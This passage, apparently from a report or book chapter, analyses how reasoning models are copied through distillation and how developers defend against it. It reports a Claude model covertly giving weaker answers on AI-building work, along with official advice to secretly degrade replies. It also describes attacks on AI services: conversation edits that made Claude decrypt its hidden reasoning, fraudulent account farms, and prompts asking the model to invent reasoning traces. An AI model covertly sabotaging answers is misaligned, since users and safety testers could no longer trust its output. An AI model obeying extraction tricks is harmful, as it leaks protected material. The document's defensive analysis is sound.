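| SL5 | The most capable states, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The budgets are upper limits. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2. The largest budget in the fourth row is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so a state that would not pay for training might still be able to steal a trained model from a developer at SL3.

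Outsiders cannot check how well developers protect their weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies do not publicly state their security levels, and that some still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops as well as in data centres. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that API access keeps its weights and source code under control. An API keeps customers from obtaining the weights, but it does not protect the file from intruders or employees.

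A developer whose security falls short of SL4 can therefore keep a model from the public and most criminals, but cannot count on keeping it from a determined state. Withholding the model is still useful because a state that steals it has reason to keep it secret, whereas a published model is available to everyone. Securing the model file does not protect the developer's knowledge of how to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal this knowledge and proposed a separate set of five security levels for it, since a thief may learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

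## 2025 and 2026: Copying reasoning models on a large scale

Keeping a model's weights secure does not stop others from training an imitation on its outputs, but Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that general imitation gave a copy ChatGPT's style and little of its ability. In late 2024, however, developers began to sell reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and these traces were much better training material. By September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies that it accused of copying the model.

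### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 × 47. A student model trained only on the answer, 1,081, has to learn to go straight from the question to that number without being shown how. A reasoning trace shows that 23 × 40 is 920, 23 × 7 is 161, and the two add up to 1,081. The student can predict each step fairly easily from the ones before it, and the same steps come up in thousands of other questions.

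Let *r* be the trace that the teacher writes between the query *x* and its answer *y*, with tokens *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>T</sub>*. The student now minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log s_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log s_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

where *r*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the part of the trace before token *t*. The last term asks for the answer only after the working, which is much easier than predicting it from the query alone, and each token of the working gives the student something further to learn.

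A developer without a teacher model can use reinforcement learning, but the model must find a correct answer before the developer can reward it. If a problem takes ten steps, and only one of four plausible moves works at each step, a model that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4<sup>10</sup> is 1,048,576). A single correct trace from a teacher model gives it all ten moves.

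When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces and showed customers summaries instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes traces as especially valuable to a copier because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. It adds that a student model can also learn from a teacher model's judgements about which of several answers is better.

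### What the open experiments found

The best public evidence of the effect comes from developers who described their own distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, under a licence that allowed others to train on its outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes six smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. About 600,000 of those examples contained reasoning.

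The same month, Muennighoff and colleagues tried a far smaller training set in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from one of Google's Gemini models, which at the time showed its reasoning in full. They kept 1,000 examples, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a model on them in 26 minutes using 16 processors.

Both groups worked with versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The table gives scores on a school mathematics competition (AIME), a set of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

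| Model | Added training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 traces from Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's version without a teacher | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek's distilled version | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

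The rows are only roughly comparable. DeepSeek started from the version of Qwen that Alibaba had not trained to follow instructions, and averaged its AIME scores over many attempts. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so s1's gain on it was nine questions, from 8 correct answers to 17. Two of the 17 came from making the model reason for longer during the test, and it scored 50.0% without this.

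DeepSeek's two versions are the cleanest comparison because they started from the same model. The version trained with reinforcement learning took more than 10,000 training steps and still scored 25 points lower on the AIME than the distilled one. The choice of examples also mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, the AIME score was 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only slightly better than training on the 1,000 they had selected.

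A thousand traces cannot contain much mathematics, so Qwen must have already learned most of what it needed, as Gudibande and colleagues' account of fine-tuning would suggest. But a reasoning model's style includes splitting a problem into steps, checking the result and starting again after a mistake, and a copy that learns these habits will solve more problems.

Later models have scored much higher. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters, which scored 86.0% on the 2024 AIME, higher than the original R1. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 questions.

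OpenAI has since tested how much a developer gains by hiding the reasoning traces. It trained two copies of one student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One copy received the exact traces, and the other received what a customer sees: final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy with the exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it was ahead only with the most computation tested, and the other copy did better with less.

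OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning traces can limit the spread of dangerous abilities. The mixed result also suggests that a rival with enough resources for further training can learn much from the summaries and answers that every customer receives. OpenAI also pointed out that a student model may learn skills useful for attacks from harmless programming answers. A developer that refuses every dangerous request can therefore still pass on some of the abilities needed to fulfill those requests.

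### The allegations, from DeepSeek to Alibaba

Some developers allow distillation, and OpenAI even offers business customers tools for it, as the American think tank CNAS (2026) notes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The difference is whether the developer permits it. Anthropic's terms, like OpenAI's, restrict the training of competing models.

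Days after R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no details. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers thought at the time that people connected with DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, also accused DeepSeek of distillation.

A year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees using methods to get around its access restrictions.

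Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had reached the model through resellers. According to Anthropic, their queries focused on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, and those grades could then guide DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

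The US government made the same accusation in April, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Chinese campaigns relied on tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. In June, Anthropic sent senators a letter accusing Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

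Three more accusations followed in September. On the 8th, American security agencies named six companies in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). These were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the last of which is also known as Zhipu. Two days later Anthropic released a report on misuse, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek* gives its total as nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) breaks down most of that total by company. The table sets these figures beside Anthropic's earlier ones:

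| Date of claim, 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million, from May to July |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million, from May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
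| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million, in June and July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. They are also hard to reconcile. In June Anthropic counted about 1,150 exchanges per account. In September it attributed more than five times as many exchanges in total to only about 3,500 accounts, or some 43,000 each. Anthropic may have defined the campaign differently the second time.

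OpenAI made the last accusation of the month. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in the first week of July, to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the 28th, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI said in November that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

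### Who sent the queries, and what for

A company can document the traffic on its own servers, so the counts of accounts and exchanges are the most reliable part of these claims. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and the counts depend on what the company classifies as distillation. Anthropic looks for a very large volume of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. Its example is a request for data analysis, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times. A business that processes many documents could produce a similar pattern, and one reseller had mixed the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers.

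Anthropic said that Moonshot had also used Claude to serve its own customers, forwarding about 300,000 of their requests in ten days and showing them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model. It accused DeepSeek of a similar practice. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. A company can save such answers for training, but it can also use them just to give customers a better service than its own model could. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training systems, which is useful to a competitor but is not distillation.

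The identity of the copiers is inferred, and the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. In February Anthropic said that it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the queries fitted the company's published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Such details are more persuasive than a network address alone, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

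OpenAI gave less detail. It blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson reports that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any for security reasons.

The strongest evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers comes from the developers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and reported its findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers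 wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These projects were small and openly described, so they confirm the practice but not the secret campaigns.

The agencies' claim that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" goes further than these documents. Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it found no instruction to distil American models. Some Chinese developers had asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

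### Replies, training data and interests

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data included answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

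The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 9 September 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. In July it had pointed to Chinese companies' long investment in basic research and claimed that American companies distilled Chinese models too, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). That counter-charge is weaker when the Chinese developer permits distillation, as DeepSeek did with R1. In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials still defended distillation but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no commitment.

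Whether distillation amounts to theft is unsettled. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) objected that American companies were calling a widely accepted technique theft. The Reuters review describes distillation as legal, and American law gives no copyright in text without a human author. The accusers therefore rely mainly on their terms of service. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, suggested that a copier who recreates a competitor's training data might also be acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

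Critics called the accusers hypocrites for training their own models on other people's work without permission. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since 2023. Fortune (2026) discussed where standard industry practice begins in its report on Anthropic's February accusation. The cases differ in law because a customer who distils Claude has accepted terms that forbid it, while an author whose book was used for training had agreed to nothing. If anything, the author has the better moral claim. The charge of hypocrisy concerns the accusers' right to complain and doesn't affect whether their figures are correct.

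Anthropic and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to complain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well the company could defend its lead over Chinese competitors. Copying makes that lead look fragile, but it may alarm investors less than the possibility that competitors can build equally good models themselves. Both companies pressed the government to act, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), and officials threatened sanctions in July.

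Anthropic also had a policy position to defend, since it supports American limits on chip exports to China. The success of models like R1 had led many people to conclude that the limits were failing. In February Anthropic replied that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that copying on this scale itself required advanced chips. If so, the limits were working better than they seemed. This argument depends on how much the copying had contributed, and Anthropic offered no measurement of that.

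### How much the copying helped

The American agencies made the strongest claim, that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of a campaign is a poor measure of its benefit. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled Qwen's AIME score with 1,000 examples, and millions of badly chosen examples might add little.

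If the largest campaign, attributed to Alibaba, yielded about 1,000 tokens of usable text from each of its 151 million exchanges, the total would be about 151 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model underlying R1, and far too little to replace pretraining. But the campaign would have supplied nearly 190 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models, so it could have been more than enough to shape how a pretrained model reasons, writes programs and uses tools.

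The agencies' account of DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, and of the 12 models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the stated collection period had ended. The agencies may have meant the new versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they describe R1 as a model released in early 2025. The list may show what DeepSeek queried later, but it cannot explain why the original R1 was so good.

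Other details call for caution. The agencies say Moonshot distilled several models, including gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data taken from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model at the time. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and Infobae describes Zhipu as the company that tried to copy Fable and then turned to an older model. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic left out.

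DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading as the price of developing a model. The figure leaves out the cost of acquiring data, whether lawfully or not. DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments.

Direct evidence also shows that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's traces. DeepSeek trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other researchers have since improved smaller models by the same method. DeepSeek conceded that the base model may have learned something from AI-written web pages, but the improvement during reinforcement learning came from rewards for correct answers.

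Helen Toner, who leads the research centre CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they kept up. Distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training, mainly by supplying data, but a developer still has to carry out the others. She warned against assuming that Chinese progress rested solely on theft, since Chinese researchers were themselves innovative. She also feared that a narrow focus on distillation would distract from the theft of weights and research secrets.

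An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to a company short of computing power because an American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team can train on the answer repeatedly.

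The most striking testimony for a large effect comes from China. In November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr quoted a researcher at a large Chinese company as saying that, since American developers had tightened their defences, a team might need ten attempts to obtain data that it used to get in one. Someone in the AI data business thought the defences could hurt Chinese developers more than the limits on chips. The speakers were anonymous, and unwire.hk notes that the original article has disappeared. One commentator on the article argued that copying had also held Chinese companies back by taking time and money from their own research. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers had given a similar warning in 2024.

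The effect of the new defences will be better evidence than any of these opinions of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If distillation is the core of their work, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones as usable data become scarcer. If it is one aid among several, the gap should widen only a little, mostly in the skills that the copiers sought from Claude, such as programming and tool use.

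## 2024 to 2026: Making a served model harder to copy

A customer of an AI service can train a student model on any answer they receive. A developer cannot remove this weakness without closing the service, but it can make answers more expensive to collect in bulk, make each answer less useful for training, or mark its answers so that a copy trained on them carries a trace. The limits that OpenAI and Google put on logprobs and logit bias in 2024 protect the last layer of a model but do little to stop a copier who needs only text.

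### Finding the accounts

Services limit how much one account can use, so a large campaign needs many accounts. Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Alibaba work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account. At that rate, collecting 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would take about 700 accounts. If Anthropic closed every account after 100 exchanges, the same collection would take 8,000 accounts. That would be harder but still feasible, since Anthropic found a single reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those it lost.

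Developers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. According to CyberInsider, the American agencies' advisory of September 2026 also suggested looking for a consumer subscription that produces as much traffic as a business, a new account that reaches its usage limit immediately, activity around the clock, and one account used from several network addresses.

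Honest customers do some of these things too. A university laboratory that shares one subscription and runs a benchmark overnight would match at least three of the descriptions. Anthropic also tightened identity checks in its programmes for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those programmes most often. The extra checks also affect honest applicants, who often have good reason to study a model but little money to pay for it.

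A campaign that splits its queries among three services may look ordinary to each of them. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that the whole industry do the same. Customers lose some privacy when companies share this information, and if one company is wrong about a customer, its competitors can repeat the mistake.

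Account controls also cannot stop a company from training on conversations that users have shared themselves, as LMSYS did with Vicuna. A company that buys such records needs no account, and the conversations came from ordinary use. The buyer cannot choose the questions, however, which is a drawback for someone who wants tens of thousands of variations on one skill.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start. Google at first showed Gemini's but soon hid them too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives fear of distillation as the likely reason. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only summaries from the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Many Anthropic models now return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic charges the same for the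 reasoning whether or not the customer sees a summary.

In a long conversation, a customer's program sends everything back to Claude with each new message, including Claude's earlier reasoning, which Anthropic encrypts in "thinking blocks". Claude could read these blocks, but customers could not. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users had found ways to edit the earlier conversation that made Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it.

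Anthropic's API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are the ones that produced it. If they differ, it returns an error, or discards the block if the customer has chosen that option. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, Claude also ignores a block that comes from an unrelated account, so a copier whose account has been closed cannot easily continue with the transcripts on another one.

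Many legitimate programs edit their own conversations. Anthropic's developer guide describes programs that insert the current time into their instructions with every request, delete old reminders, or summarise the oldest messages to save space. If such a program keeps the later thinking blocks, it fails the check until somebody rewrites it. Discarding the blocks avoids the error but can make Claude write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Scientists who study whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers lose more, because they can no longer read the reasoning.

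A copier who can't see a model's reasoning traces can still ask the model for a substitute. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible explanation rather than the original trace, but a student model can still train on it, and OpenAI's experiment suggested that a student can learn a good deal without the exact traces.

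### What fell by 90 to 99%

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Anthropic had cut the copying of Claude by up to 99%. The number comes from one Anthropic post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which cites "early evidence" and gives a range of about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as measuring "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which the company put at 10 to 100 times lower than before. Anthropic was therefore counting hidden reasoning that leaked from its own service. It did not count the final answers that copiers collected or test whether any copy had become worse.

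The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures behind the fall. Anthropic restricted how reasoning could move between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and punished persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Some bans came within two hours of an operation starting, and the charges began on 24 September, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Without charges for failed attempts, a copier could keep trying until something worked.

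KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the figure and that copiers may have moved to other providers. The figure also covers only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. Suppose copiers took 120 million reasoning tokens a week, of which Anthropic detected 100 million. If the detected part fell by 99% and the rest stayed the same, the total would fall by 82.5%, to 21 million.

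The claim has some outside support. 36Kr's anonymous source suggested that Chinese teams now need ten attempts where one used to be enough, which would mean the same effort yields 90% less. But a large campaign could lose most of its data and still have a lot left. One percent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is still 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

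Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to achieve this. It says the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

### Spoiling the lesson

Another approach is to let copiers have the text but make it bad to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks its tokens, so that its reasoning still leads to the right answer but harms a student that trains on it. The developer does not know what model the copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy, with weights *θ<sub>P</sub>*. The developer also needs a loss, *ℓ*, that measures how badly the proxy does on the tasks the developer wants to protect.

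In principle, the developer could take each token that the teacher might write next, train the proxy on it for one small step and see whether *ℓ* rises. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would mean 100,000 training steps and tests for every token of output. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They compute once, in advance, the direction in which the proxy's weights would have to move to make *ℓ* rise fastest, written ∇*ℓ*. They then keep a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance *ε* in that direction, which makes it slightly worse at the tasks. Each candidate token *v* gets the score

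$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\ \theta_P + \varepsilon \nabla \ell) - \log p(v \mid x;\ \theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

where *x* is the text so far. A token scores highly if the worsened proxy finds it more likely than the normal one does, and a student that learns to write such tokens moves towards the worsened proxy. The teacher, with weights *θ<sub>T</sub>*, then picks its next token with probability proportional to

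$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(v \mid x;\ \theta_T) + \lambda \hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here *τ* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the poison. Suppose the temperature is 1, *λ* is 0.5, and the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, with scores of −1, 1 and 1. The new probabilities are about 0.356, 0.643 and 0.002. The second token, which already had a substantial probability, overtakes the first, while the third stays rare despite its high score. Keeping unlikely tokens rare is how the method tries to keep the answers good.

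Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the student. The poison worked even though the proxy and the student had different designs. While the teacher was still 70% accurate, training on its traces made the student worse. Ordinary high-temperature sampling, which also produces bad training text, had that effect only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* summarises the trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a loss of about 40% of the student's accuracy and 20% of the teacher's.

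That is a good trade-off in a laboratory but a poor one for a business, because every paying customer gets the worse answers. The proxy must also run twice for each token. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this adds about 86% to the computation, though the increase would be much smaller for a large commercial model.

Later work casts doubt on how long the damage lasts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned a teacher's traces at three strengths, trained a small Qwen model on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. It concludes that the defences easily break after this last step. Antidistillation sampling aims to leave the student worse immediately after distillation, but a developer that can afford reinforcement learning treats distillation as a starting point. The defence may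 therefore work best against copiers with few resources, who are not the ones that worry Anthropic and OpenAI most.

### Worse answers for suspects only

A developer can degrade only the answers it sends to suspected copiers, which leaves most customers unaffected. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended this in September 2026, advising companies to "subtly alter responses". According to CyberInsider, the agencies meant this for high-confidence cases, and the changes could include shallower reasoning or a switch to a weaker model. A banned copier knows at once to move to another account, but one who does not notice the altered answers keeps paying for bad data and training on it.

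The agencies also reported that the copiers test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers have no system for doing this, so those whom the developer suspected by mistake are the least likely to notice altered answers.

Like a detector of machine-written text, even a very accurate classifier will wrongly flag many innocent requests when extraction attempts are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million requests are extraction attempts, and that the classifier catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. That adds 9,990 innocent requests, about half of all those flagged. Evidence from coordinated accounts would lower that share. But while a customer whose request is blocked knows it and can complain, a programmer who gets a subtly worse answer may put the faulty code into use.

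Safety testers are especially likely to be mistaken for people distilling the model, because both ask thousands of similar questions about one skill. If the developer secretly weakened the model's answers, the testers would publish inaccurate results. Even if the developer had not done so, the testers could not rule it out.

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help with building advanced language models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and distinguished the policy from its measures against distillation, which users could see. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and reported that Anthropic reversed the policy after widespread outrage among researchers. Three months later, the agencies recommended hidden changes against distillation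 as well. Visible refusals and bans give the copier more information than hidden changes do, but they let an innocent customer appeal, and outside measurements of the model remain trustworthy.

### Tracing a copy

A developer that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to watermark the model's text with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into green and red lists at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, and a text with far more of them than chance would produce probably came from the model.

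In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up traces of the preference. An investigator collects text from the suspected copy and counts its green tokens. If *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *T* the number of tokens and *S* the number that are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{S - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

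Suppose half the vocabulary is green. A model that never saw the watermarked text should write about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000. If the suspect model writes 5,200, *z* is 4, and an unexposed model would score that high only about once in 30,000 tests. The same 52% in a sample of 1,000 tokens would be weak evidence, since an unexposed model would reach it about one time in nine. The investigator must also count a repeated phrase only once, because the copies are not independent evidence.

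The test's false-positive rate is the chance that an innocent model scores so high, and the investigator can choose it beforehand. The choice matters when there are many suspects, because at a rate of one in 1,000, someone who tests 100 innocent models has nearly a 10% chance of accusing at least one.

A copier who mixes the teacher's answers with other text weakens the trace. If the excess of green tokens shrinks in proportion to the teacher's share of the training data, a detector needs a hundred times as much text to reach the same *z* when that share falls to a tenth. Sander and colleagues still detected watermarked instructions that made up only 5% of the fine-tuning text, with a false-positive rate below one in 100,000. The suspect model's weights were public, so they could examine its predictions directly. This is often possible in practice, because several of the accused Chinese companies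 publish their weights.

In the most realistic situations, the team found copying difficult to detect without a watermark, so a developer has to watermark its answers before anyone copies them. Watermarking restricts the model's choice of words, and computer code and short factual answers leave little room for it. Rewording the answers before training on them would also weaken the trace.

Fingerprints rely on particular answers instead of a general pattern. Krishna and colleagues, who copied BERT classifiers with nonsense queries, also tried giving wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and recording them. A student tends to memorise these answers, so the owner can later put the same queries to a suspected copy and check for the wrong answers. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of giving five or more out of 20 is roughly one in 700,000. The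 drawback is that some honest customers receive the planted errors. The logit signatures that Finlayson and colleagues studied do not help here because a student has its own last layer.

Neither method shows how the copier got the text. A model could also test positive because its developer bought records of other people's conversations, or because its training data included web pages containing the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek said of its base model. The statistics can establish that a model learned from Claude, but only account records can connect that to fraud.

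### Contracts, secrets and sanctions

The accusers rely mainly on their terms of service, which bind only those who accept them. Someone who buys conversations from a third party may not have accepted any terms. A judgment from an American court is also hard to enforce against a company with little property in the United States. The terms have more effect on people willing to obey them, such as the Stanford group that built Alpaca.

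Copyright offers developers little help, since a model's output has no human author and OpenAI's terms assign any rights in it to the customer. Trade secret law, which Helen Toner raised in her Senate testimony, is more promising. It protects valuable information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, which describes hidden reasoning much better than answers sent to millions of customers. But the law also allows people to take apart a product they obtained honestly to learn how it works, so a court would have to decide whether access through fake accounts counts as honest. Encrypting the reasoning traces might keep most of them from copiers and, if a case came to trial, help Anthropic show that it had tried to keep them secret.

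The American government could also impose the sanctions that officials threatened in July 2026, which could cut a company off from American suppliers without a trial over its contract. The September advisory only makes recommendations that no company has to follow. Sanctions and lawsuits both come after the copying, and by then a company may have published the weights of its new model.

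## 2026: Restricted release, and how long a lead lasts

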